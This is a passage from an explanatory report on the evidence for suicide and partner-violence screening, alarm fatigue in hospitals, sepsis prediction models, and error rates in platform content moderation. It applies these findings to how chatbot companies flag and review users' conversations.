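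The USPSTF found no trial comparing screened with unscreened adolescents for either depression or suicide risk. It still recommended depression screening on indirect grounds, because reasonably accurate tests exist and treatment helps adolescents who have depression. The evidence was too weak to support the same argument for suicide risk. The USPSTF found only one acceptable study of a screening tool, and the tool's specificity was 60%. The treatment trials that measured outcomes such as attempts and deaths were too small to be conclusive.

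### Screening with and without follow-up

The ED-SAFE study tested the effects of screening and follow-up separately. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports the results from eight emergency departments in seven US states, where the study ran in three phases between 2010 and 2013. In the first phase, staff treated patients as usual. In the second, they asked every patient about suicide risk. In the third, they continued the universal screening and added an intervention for patients at risk.

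In each phase, the researchers enrolled adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the past week, and followed them for a year through telephone interviews and medical records.

| Phase | Participants | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Universal screening plus intervention | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

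Screening alone made no measurable difference. In the third phase, participants made about 30% fewer attempts than in the first, and one fewer person attempted suicide for every 22 who received the intervention. The drop in the number of attempts only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance, and the drop in the share of people attempting suicide reached it only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Five participants died by suicide, two in the first phase and three in the third, which is far too few to show an effect on deaths.

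The intervention had three parts. A physician was supposed to make a second risk assessment using a standard form, a nurse was supposed to provide a safety plan, and advisors telephoned the patient up to seven times over the following year. The advisors, nearly all of them psychologists or psychology fellows, could also call a relative or friend whom the patient had chosen. The hospital parts mostly didn't happen as planned. According to the records, physicians used the standard form for only 17 of 502 patients, and 37% of the patients who took a first call remembered getting a written safety plan. The calls reached more people, with 61% completing at least one and half of those completing six or more. When a patient didn't pick up, the advisor left a voicemail, then sent a personal letter if the call never took place. The effects of the three parts can't be separated, but the calls and letters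 seem the most likely cause of any benefit.

ED-SAFE compared phases that followed one another instead of randomized groups, so another change at the hospitals could explain part of the difference. The researchers did check for seasonal effects, and they knew of no major change in how the hospitals treated suicidal patients.

ED-SAFE is also weaker evidence against universal screening than the table suggests. Clinicians had already identified every participant as at risk, whereas universal screening is meant to help people whose risk nobody has noticed. The study followed few, if any, of them. Participants in all three phases also received research calls that checked on their safety and connected anyone in danger to a crisis line, which may have prevented some attempts even under usual care. For patients whose risk is already recognized, ED-SAFE suggests that adding a universal screen makes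 little difference and that sustained contact may make some.

Sustained contact is expensive, and *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the ED-SAFE intervention as cost-effective but hard to keep going without research support. According to *Using a Tablet-Based App to Deliver Evidence-Based Practices for Suicidal Patients*, few emergency departments have the time and staff even for the suicide-prevention practices that accreditors expect. By Wilson and Jungner's criteria, this is a failure of capacity. A better test would worsen the shortage by sending more patients to the same few clinicians.

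### Finding the people who later attempt suicide

A screen can be very good at recognizing suicidal thoughts and still miss most of the people who go on to attempt suicide. Many hospitals that treat children use the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about wishing to be dead, feeling that one's family would be better off if one were dead, recent thoughts of killing oneself, and any past attempt. *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment* gives the ASQ's sensitivity as 96.9% and its specificity as 87.6%. Those figures measure how closely its results match those of a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts.

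Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, used later suicide attempts as the measure instead. They studied 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 at one children's emergency department in the northeastern United States. Staff asked the ASQ questions, and patients with a positive but not acute result then answered a second set. The researchers also trained an algorithm on medical records, including diagnoses and past attempts, and tested it on patients whose records were not used in training. For a fair comparison, they set its threshold to flag the same share of patients as the staff had. The hospital later treated 495 of the patients, or 2.5%, for a suicide attempt.

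| | In-person screening | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity | 37% | 51% |
| Specificity | 93% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 16% |

Each method identified people the other missed. Of the 495, 125 were identified only by the algorithm, 55 only by the questions, and 126 by both. Neither method identified the remaining 38%.

The comparison probably slightly understates how well the questions performed relative to the algorithm. Patients who screened positive went on to further assessment and help, and if that help prevented an attempt, these figures count the patient as a false positive. This affected the algorithm's results less because nobody acted on its flags, although it still affected them for patients whom both methods flagged. The study also counted as low risk the 12% of patients whom staff never screened, but that had little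 effect, since only 12 of them later attempted suicide.

The algorithm's advantage came from the patients' histories. Those it flagged had typically made three hospital visits and received 11 diagnoses, compared with two visits and eight diagnoses for those who screened positive. It would have much less data on a teenager who had never been to the hospital, while the four questions work on a first visit.

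Aseltine and colleagues acknowledge the standard criticism of such algorithms, which goes back to a 2019 review by Belsher and colleagues, *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*. In most of the models the review examined, at most about 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. The newer algorithm has a predictive value of 16%, but its task is easier because it predicts attempts, which are far more common than deaths, among emergency patients, many of whom have a psychiatric history. At a base rate of 0.15%, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

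Aseltine and colleagues reply that their model is accurate enough to be cost-effective by the thresholds that Ross and colleagues calculated for primary care. Those thresholds assume that follow-up calls or therapy prevent attempts. The trials that the Task Force pooled in 2023 do not justify confidence in that assumption, and researchers have not established that treatment has this effect for people found by screening.

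### Everyone, or only known patients

The argument for asking every patient is that people who die by suicide often see a doctor beforehand for something else. The USPSTF reports that 83% of them had visited primary care in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before death. Screening only psychiatric patients would have missed many of those without a diagnosis.

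Universal screening finds more people at risk. DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, studied 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 in a pediatric emergency department and concluded that screening more than doubled the detection of suicide risk compared with usual care. Patients who screened positive were also more likely to return to the hospital for suicide-related reasons. Rogers, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*, found that among patients who came back within six months, those rated high risk were 15.5 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those rated minimal risk. These findings suggest that screening results help predict later suicidal behavior, but they don't show that acting on the results prevented any harm.

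Universal screening has a much lower yield than screening only patients with psychiatric complaints. In one of the 11 studies covered by the review *Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Youths in the Emergency Department*, 47% of patients who came with psychiatric complaints screened positive, compared with 4% of those who came for other reasons. Staff would have to screen about two patients with psychiatric complaints to get one positive result, but about 24 of the others. Across the studies in the review, between 17% and 86% of eligible young people took part. Research staff did the screening in most of the studies, so ordinary hospitals might do less well.

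Supporters think universal screening is worth the extra effort. MDedge reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, with experts from the National Institute of Mental Health, recommend screening everyone aged 12 and older, and children aged 8 to 11 when there is a clinical reason. Kimberly Roaten told MDedge that universal screening at Parkland, a public hospital in Dallas, had added minimal cost and workload because the program reserves its most expensive resources for the patients at greatest risk. Matching resources to risk in this way is the same idea as setting a separate threshold for each response.

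Bridge, Birmaher and Brent, who support universal screening, responded to the Task Force in *Pediatrics*. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Teens* (2023), they argue that the ASQ and a newer adaptive test do predict suicidal behavior, and that depression screening is a less accurate substitute. They add that a teenager with a false positive often has another mental health disorder and may benefit from the attention.

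Part of this disagreement is about which studies count as evidence. The USPSTF left out several tools because it could not establish their accuracy using its own methods, while supporters consider the same tools validated. There is some evidence for both positions. The ASQ does identify young people at higher risk, but the protocol that Aseltine and colleagues tested missed almost two thirds of those who later attempted suicide.

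Critics also object to universal screening on practical grounds. Craig Bryan, a psychologist at Ohio State University, told MDedge that suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so a patient's answer soon goes out of date. He also described health system leaders who resist universal screening because they lack the staff to handle the referrals. Paul Nestadt, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that suicidal thoughts are common but suicide is rare, and that many people who die by suicide had denied having such thoughts when asked.

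ACEP Now (2015), a magazine for emergency physicians, described a poor early screen with four questions, one of which was whether something very stressful had happened in the past few weeks. About 42% of patients screened positive, but a second check found only 1.5% to be true positives. The sample was small and newer tools are better, but the magazine's questions are still relevant: whether every patient who screens positive needs a psychiatrist, whether someone should watch them until a doctor arrives, and who is liable if a patient goes home and dies.

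A randomized trial of universal against targeted screening would help, but it would have to be very large to measure suicide attempts, and even larger to measure deaths. In 2014 and again in 2023, the Task Force called for research comparing the two. Until someone runs such a trial, it seems most sensible for each hospital to decide based on its capacity to treat people. A hospital that can see every patient within days of a positive result has a better case for screening everyone than one that can only give out a phone number.

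### Whether asking does harm

Most evidence suggests that asking people about suicide does not put the idea into their heads, which has long been a worry. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly gave high school students in New York State a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. A meta-analysis cited by Bridge and his co-authors and summarized by SPRC covered 13 studies, four of which included 2,915 adolescents in total. It found no increase in suicidal behavior and no psychological stress from screening.

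The two-week trial of 443 adults is slightly less reassuring. Patients screened for suicide risk scored higher than unscreened patients on two of three measures of suicidal thoughts. The differences were not statistically significant, but the trial had too few patients to rule out a small harm.

Larger harms may follow a positive answer. The USPSTF lists unnecessary referrals and treatment, labeling, anxiety and stigma, and says that evidence on all of them is limited. Treatment also has risks. In trials of newer antidepressants among adults up to age 65, 0.7% of those taking the drugs attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those on placebo. That risk may be acceptable for a person whose depression the drug relieves, but it is not worth taking for someone who was prescribed the drug because of a false positive.

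### Partner violence

Unlike suicide screening, screening for partner violence has been tested in sizable randomized trials that followed women for a year or more. Routine questions bring more abuse to clinicians' attention, but it is much less clear whether this makes women safer or healthier.

*Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings* (MacMillan et al., 2009) describes a trial in clinics and emergency departments in Ontario. One group of women answered questions about abuse before seeing a clinician, who received the result. The other group answered them after the visit, so the clinician didn't have the result. Over the next 18 months, abused women in the screened group did not experience significantly less violence than those in the other group. Their quality of life improved slightly more, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed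 for the many women who had dropped out. The screened women reported no harm from the questions.

*Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life* (Klevens et al., 2012) compared three groups of women in Chicago primary care clinics. One group answered questions about partner violence on a computer, and those who disclosed abuse received a list of local services. A second group received the list without any questions, which is equivalent to a chatbot showing every user a permanent crisis link. A third received neither. A year later, the three groups did not differ measurably in quality of life or in how much violence they had experienced.

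Despite these trials, the Task Force recommended in 2018 that clinicians screen women of reproductive age for partner violence, on the condition that women who screen positive get ongoing support or a referral to it. The programs that seemed to help had offered repeated counseling or home visits and, as in ED-SAFE, kept in touch with people for months.

### From the clinic to the chat window

A chatbot company that measures its classifier's accuracy but never checks what happens to flagged users has done only the first part of what Wilson and Jungner asked for. The mild responses that chatbots can easily deliver, such as a list of services or online exercises, have the weakest record in these trials. However, none of the trials tested a crisis banner, and a hotline number that appears while someone is writing about suicide may work better than a sheet of paper handed over at a clinic.

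Accuracy figures transfer much less well to chat. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (2024), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that 3–8% of emergency patients have suicidal thoughts when screened. That is far above OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for ChatGPT users, although the two figures measure different things. Hospital tools also rely on answers to direct questions, while a chat classifier has to infer risk from whatever the user writes.

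Chat monitoring's one real advantage is timing. Bryan's objection that suicidal thoughts change within hours applies less to software that reads each new message.

The largest difference is consent. When a nurse asks about suicide, the patient can tell they are being screened and can refuse to answer. In one of the emergency department studies in *Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Youths in the Emergency Department*, about 35% of the young people staff approached did not agree to participate. Refusing can still have consequences, since the ASQ counts an unanswered question as a positive result.

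Most chat users are not asked whether they agree to be screened. They write to the chatbot for some other purpose, and the company checks the text under terms they may never have read. The company therefore lacks the most direct evidence on one of Wilson and Jungner's criteria, whether people find the test acceptable. A hospital can count the patients who refuse screening, but a chatbot company that screens every conversation will record full participation no matter how much its users dislike it.

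It also limits what the reassuring trials can show. They found that asking people directly about suicide does not seem to make them suicidal, but they did not test what happens when software reads a private conversation and passes it to a stranger. Trials that vary what patients are told about confidentiality are closer to that problem. A chatbot that openly asked users about suicidal thoughts, and explained what would happen after each answer, would be much more like the screening researchers have studied.

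## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and among reviewers

Human review improves a screen only if reviewers stay attentive to flags that are mostly wrong. Hospital staff have long faced a similar problem with bedside monitors, which sound an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a set limit. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

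### Unreliable alarms and rare targets

People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

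Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. A person who answers a random quarter of the alarms will catch only a quarter of the emergencies. If a 25% chance of an emergency justifies a response, then every alarm with that chance should get one, as the action threshold also implies. A reviewer who matched the 12% reliability of the flags in the earlier example would take only about one flag in eight seriously.

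People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no alarm is involved. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searching for rare targets were about as good at telling a target from other objects as people searching for more common ones, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. They therefore missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be inflated.

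Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half correct their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a target, those who couldn't correct themselves missed 31% of the targets, while those who could missed 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many searchers had noticed the target but had already pressed the button for "absent" out of habit. Their participants took less than three seconds per image on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

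Working more slowly and with more skill may not remove the effect entirely. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Another explanation is mind wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues consider the main one, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

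### Nurses and monitor alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco medical center for 31 days in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and medical records and judged 88.8% false.

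Even correct alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Similarly, a screening system can correctly flag a chatbot user who expresses suicidal thoughts but is in no immediate danger.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied how staff responded to alarms, whereas Drew and colleagues measured only the alarms. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, they filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1% on a general ward needed action. The researchers timed how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm went off and no clinician was in the room. They compared those times with the number of alarms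 needing no action from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modeled response time, intensive care | Modeled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the slowdown after the heaviest exposure came from a minority of very late responses. The median observed response time after 80 or more such alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of the alarms in the heaviest group went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, while the slowest quarter in the lightest group went unanswered for about 18 minutes or longer. The heaviest group had only 58 alarms, so these figures are rough. Still, a company that checked only its reviewers' median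 response time could miss a similar slowdown.

The result may have causes other than fatigue. The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse who has learned that one child's monitor goes off whenever the child wriggles may also be right not to hurry.

A larger follow-up study suggests that nurses do distinguish between alarms. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the study covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children, and that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. Response times also rose by 15% with every hour of a shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours.

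### Repeated reminders

Electronic reminders in a doctor's office are closer to the flags a chat reviewer sees, because the doctor has to read each one and decide whether to act. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. They received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and a typical clinician accepted about 19%.

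Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and clinicians did not accept new reminders less often as the months passed. Ancker and colleagues therefore found support for overload, in which people get too much uninformative material at once, but not for a gradual loss of interest in a familiar alert. These are correlations, and clinicians with more complicated patients also received more reminders, although the analysis adjusted for the patients' other illnesses.

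If the same holds for chat reviewers, hiring more of them would help less than it seems unless each one also sees fewer useless flags. A small share of users probably accounts for many of the false flags, and if so, repeat flags on the same user deserve particular attention. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports a similar concentration on inpatient wards, where 9–25% of patients account for most of the alarms.

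Some staff stop paying attention to bad alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician said of a hospital's records system, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". Such a system might score well in a survey of how tired staff feel.

### The Epic sepsis model

Better software reduces false alarms, but one widely used hospital model suggests that most flags can still be wrong. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis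 a higher score than one who doesn't, and chance would give 0.5. The model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of its flags were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026). Areas under the curve elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

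Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve rose to 0.82–0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the original version.

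Counting alerts instead of patients makes the burden on staff look heavier, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

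The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between health systems, from 14 at one to 37 at another. A chatbot company that sets one threshold for every country, age group and language may get very different results across them.

### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, waiting a few seconds before sounding them, ranking them by urgency, or switching off the least useful ones. There is some evidence that these changes lower the number of alarms, but much less evidence on whether staff then miss more emergencies.

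Many hospital alarms could be eliminated. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites earlier observational studies in which about 72–99% of monitor alarms needed no action or were clinically irrelevant. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers choose settings with low specificity, and that units and patients need customized solutions. A short delay should remove alarms that stop on their own. Drew and colleagues found that brief spikes in one part of the heart signal contributed to excess alarms, and recommend letting hospitals set a delay for these alarms.

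*Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (2024) describes a hospital team that used staff feedback to adjust its alarm thresholds four times, until monitors produced 2.3 alarms per patient per day. In the results for 736 neurological and neurosurgical patients, emergency calls to the rapid-response team fell, but changes in intensive care transfers and unplanned deaths were not statistically significant. The comparison was with the months before the hospital introduced continuous monitoring, so it can't show whether the final thresholds were safer than the earlier, noisier ones. The review also describes a simulation of different alarm limits and delays on 94,575 hours of monitoring data from 3,430 patients, which can estimate the number of alarms but not how staff would respond to them.

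Silencing repeat alerts reduces their number without making them more accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppressed further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first one. The total fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still wrong. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after the hospital discontinued irrelevant ones. This is encouraging, but a lower override rate doesn't prove that nobody needed the discontinued alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found only single-site studies showing the feasibility of tiered alerts, which interrupt clinicians only for the most serious warnings, and of software that learns which alerts to suppress.

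Safety is hard to measure because real emergencies are rare. In the video study, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action. If a new threshold had raised the share of missed emergencies from 2% to 4%, the researchers would have seen one extra miss, which could easily be chance. A study that finds no loss of safety is therefore only weak evidence that a change was safe.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, found only eight studies that evaluated ways to reduce monitor alarms. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, by Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), found that benefits varied, and found little direct evidence about how well staff kept watch over patients or whether improvements lasted.

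### People who read flagged chats

Applying these findings to people who review flagged chats is an inference, because reading a conversation takes longer than glancing at an X-ray and requires more interpretation than hearing a beep. The same caution applies to moderators who review posts and to school staff who receive alerts about students.

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flagged conversation can read 96 in an eight-hour day. If 12% of the flags are correct, about 12 of those conversations will be real cases, which is probably enough to keep the reviewer alert. In the earlier example of planned murder, fewer than 1% of flags were correct, so many reviewers would finish the day without seeing a real case. Participants in the study by Wolfe and his co-authors missed 30% of targets when targets were about that rare.

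Having five minutes per file should protect reviewers from the hasty button-pressing that Fleck and Mitroff observed, but not from wandering attention. A growing backlog would also pressure them to read faster. A button that reopens the previous case would be a simple precaution.

The rarity of real danger could also lead reviewers to escalate too many conversations. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied along a continuum, without learning whether their answers were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. Distress in chats also varies along a continuum, and reviewers rarely find out what happened to the user. After a week of harmless files, a reviewer might start to escalate sad messages that would have seemed ordinary on Monday. Laboratory results therefore don't settle whether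 tired reviewers would miss more people in danger or escalate more people who are safe.

In the pooled search experiments, telling people after every image whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because it kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback have the opposite effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for the prevalence effect, and only these bursts improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. A company could copy this by regularly giving reviewers a batch of known cases with a high share of real emergencies, but it would have to accept more needless escalations.

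Reviewers are likely to agree less often about chats than about heart rhythms. The four nurse scientists who checked alarms for Drew and colleagues reached 95% reliability, but they had taken a ten-week course, followed written criteria and met every week to discuss cases. They could also check whether blood pressure had dropped when the heart supposedly stopped. Chat reviewers have no such measurement to help them interpret a sentence like "I can't do this any more". The 71–77% agreement among the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies seems a more realistic guide. At that level, the outcome for a user who sends an ambiguous message depends partly on which reviewer reads it.

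The material can also harm the people who read it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't establish how common such harm is, and those moderators saw graphic images and videos as well as text. Still, it is distressing to read suicide plans all day and seldom learn whether the writers survived. Rotating reviewers to easier work would limit their exposure, but doing so often would leave fewer experienced people to judge the hardest cases.

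Warnings can be missed for reasons other than fatigue. Before the 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had reviewed and banned the attacker's account but decided not to alert the police. If the referral criteria were the problem, more attentive reviewers would not have changed that decision.

### Automatic triage

Companies can reply that reviewers don't have to read flags in the order they arrive, because software can sort them by urgency, group repeats from one user and dismiss obvious errors. In the earlier example, 1,350 of the 11,335 flags per million users were correct. If triage sent 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones to an urgent queue, that queue would hold 3,212 flags, 38% of them correct. Reviewers who read only the urgent queue would have 72% fewer flags to read.

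The other 8,123 files would still include 135 people in danger, about 1.7% of that queue. If nobody reads those files, the company misses all 135. If reviewers do read them, real cases will be about as rare as the targets were when Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of them, and the software will already have labeled the files as routine. Triage may still reduce total misses, because most people in danger are now in a queue where reviewers expect to find them.

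Reviewers may also defer to the software's ranking. The experiment with students suggests that if a "routine" label is right 98% of the time, people who match their effort to its reliability will rarely question it. People giving a second opinion may likewise defer to the first. In the nurse study by Bonafide and colleagues, a physician reviewed assessments that research assistants had already made and agreed with them about 97% of the time. Some of that agreement may have arisen because the physician knew the first answer.

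A company can measure how much its reviewers defer to the software by putting known emergencies in the routine queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also hide the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, although this would lose some of the time that triage was supposed to save.

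## False positives in content moderation and message scanning

Social media companies were screening posts automatically long before chatbots became popular. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires them to disclose the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Many of the posts they remove are spam, nudity or insults, so the figures provide little information about people in danger, but they do show how hard it is to measure a screen's errors, even at companies that have to report them.

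### What the error figures count

Facebook's published figures would support an error rate of 3%, 4%, 9% or 35%, depending on which one a reader picks.

| Measure | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Posts restored after a complaint, as a share of all removed posts | 3.3% | EU, January–June 2025 |
| Automated actions later reversed, as a share of all automated actions (with Instagram) | 4.1% | EU, January–June 2025 |
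| Wrong automated decisions, as a share of decisions against content | 4% | EU, July–December 2025 |
| Wrong removals, as a share of all removals | about 9% | Worldwide, mid-2026 |
| Posts restored after a complaint, as a share of complaints | 35% | EU, January–June 2025 |

The figures for the first half of 2025 come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), and the worldwide figure from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The other 4% comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compares eight platforms.

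The worldwide figure is the most informative because it includes mistakes that nobody complained about. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the figure comes from people re-examining a sample of removed items and labeling each one as breaking the rules or not. Sometimes a second person also labels the items, and a third settles disagreements. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of removals that were correct.

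Figures based on appeals depend on how many people appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Of the wronged users, 5% appeal (50 people), as do 2% of the users who broke the rules (180 people). The platform restores 40 of the 50 wrongly removed posts under appeal and none of the others. It can then report that it reversed only 0.4% of its removals, although 10% were wrong. If appealing became easier and 30% of the wronged users did it, the reversal rate would rise to 2.4% and the share of appeals that succeed would rise from 17% to 50%, even though the number of mistakes stayed the same.

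This matters even more for chatbots. Users can notice when a post is removed and object, but if a reviewer reads a flagged conversation and dismisses it, the user has nothing to appeal and will probably never find out. A chatbot company could therefore report almost no reversals however often its classifier was wrong.

### Error figures by platform

Large platforms first used a common EU reporting template in reports due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for automated moderation in the second half of 2025.

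| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 86% | 0.15% | 98.9% |

Recall is another name for sensitivity, and accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100%, presumably because nearly all posts are harmless and the software leaves them alone. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for measuring how well software detects rare problems.

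The other columns aren't safe to compare either, because the platforms seem to have measured different things. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same six months, and TikTok gave the same figure as its recall. If it is the same statistic, it measures the share of detected violations that software handled alone and leaves out violations that nobody detected. YouTube's recall is so low that it probably reflects an unusual definition too. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one sample, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%.

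Trujillo and colleagues found other mismatches. YouTube reported about 30 million removals of users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but the EU database that is supposed to list them all contains only 170,000. X reported to the database that almost none of its decisions were automated, although it made them nearly instantly. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all of these data, which seems right. The precision figures are probably the most usable, and they suggest that between one in 500 and one in seven automated decisions against content were wrong.

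Meta's report for the first half of 2025 also breaks down Facebook's removals in the EU by type of content.

| Type of content | Posts removed | Complaints, as a share of removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored posts, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 15% | 46% | 6.8% |
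| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 14% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All types | 23,800,120 | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

The percentages are approximate because some complaints concern posts removed in an earlier period. Complaints tended to succeed more often in categories where software made most of the removals. Software made 94% of the removals for nudity and 68% of those for suicide and self-injury, but only 11% of those for violence and incitement. Software may make more mistakes than people do, or reviewers may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague.

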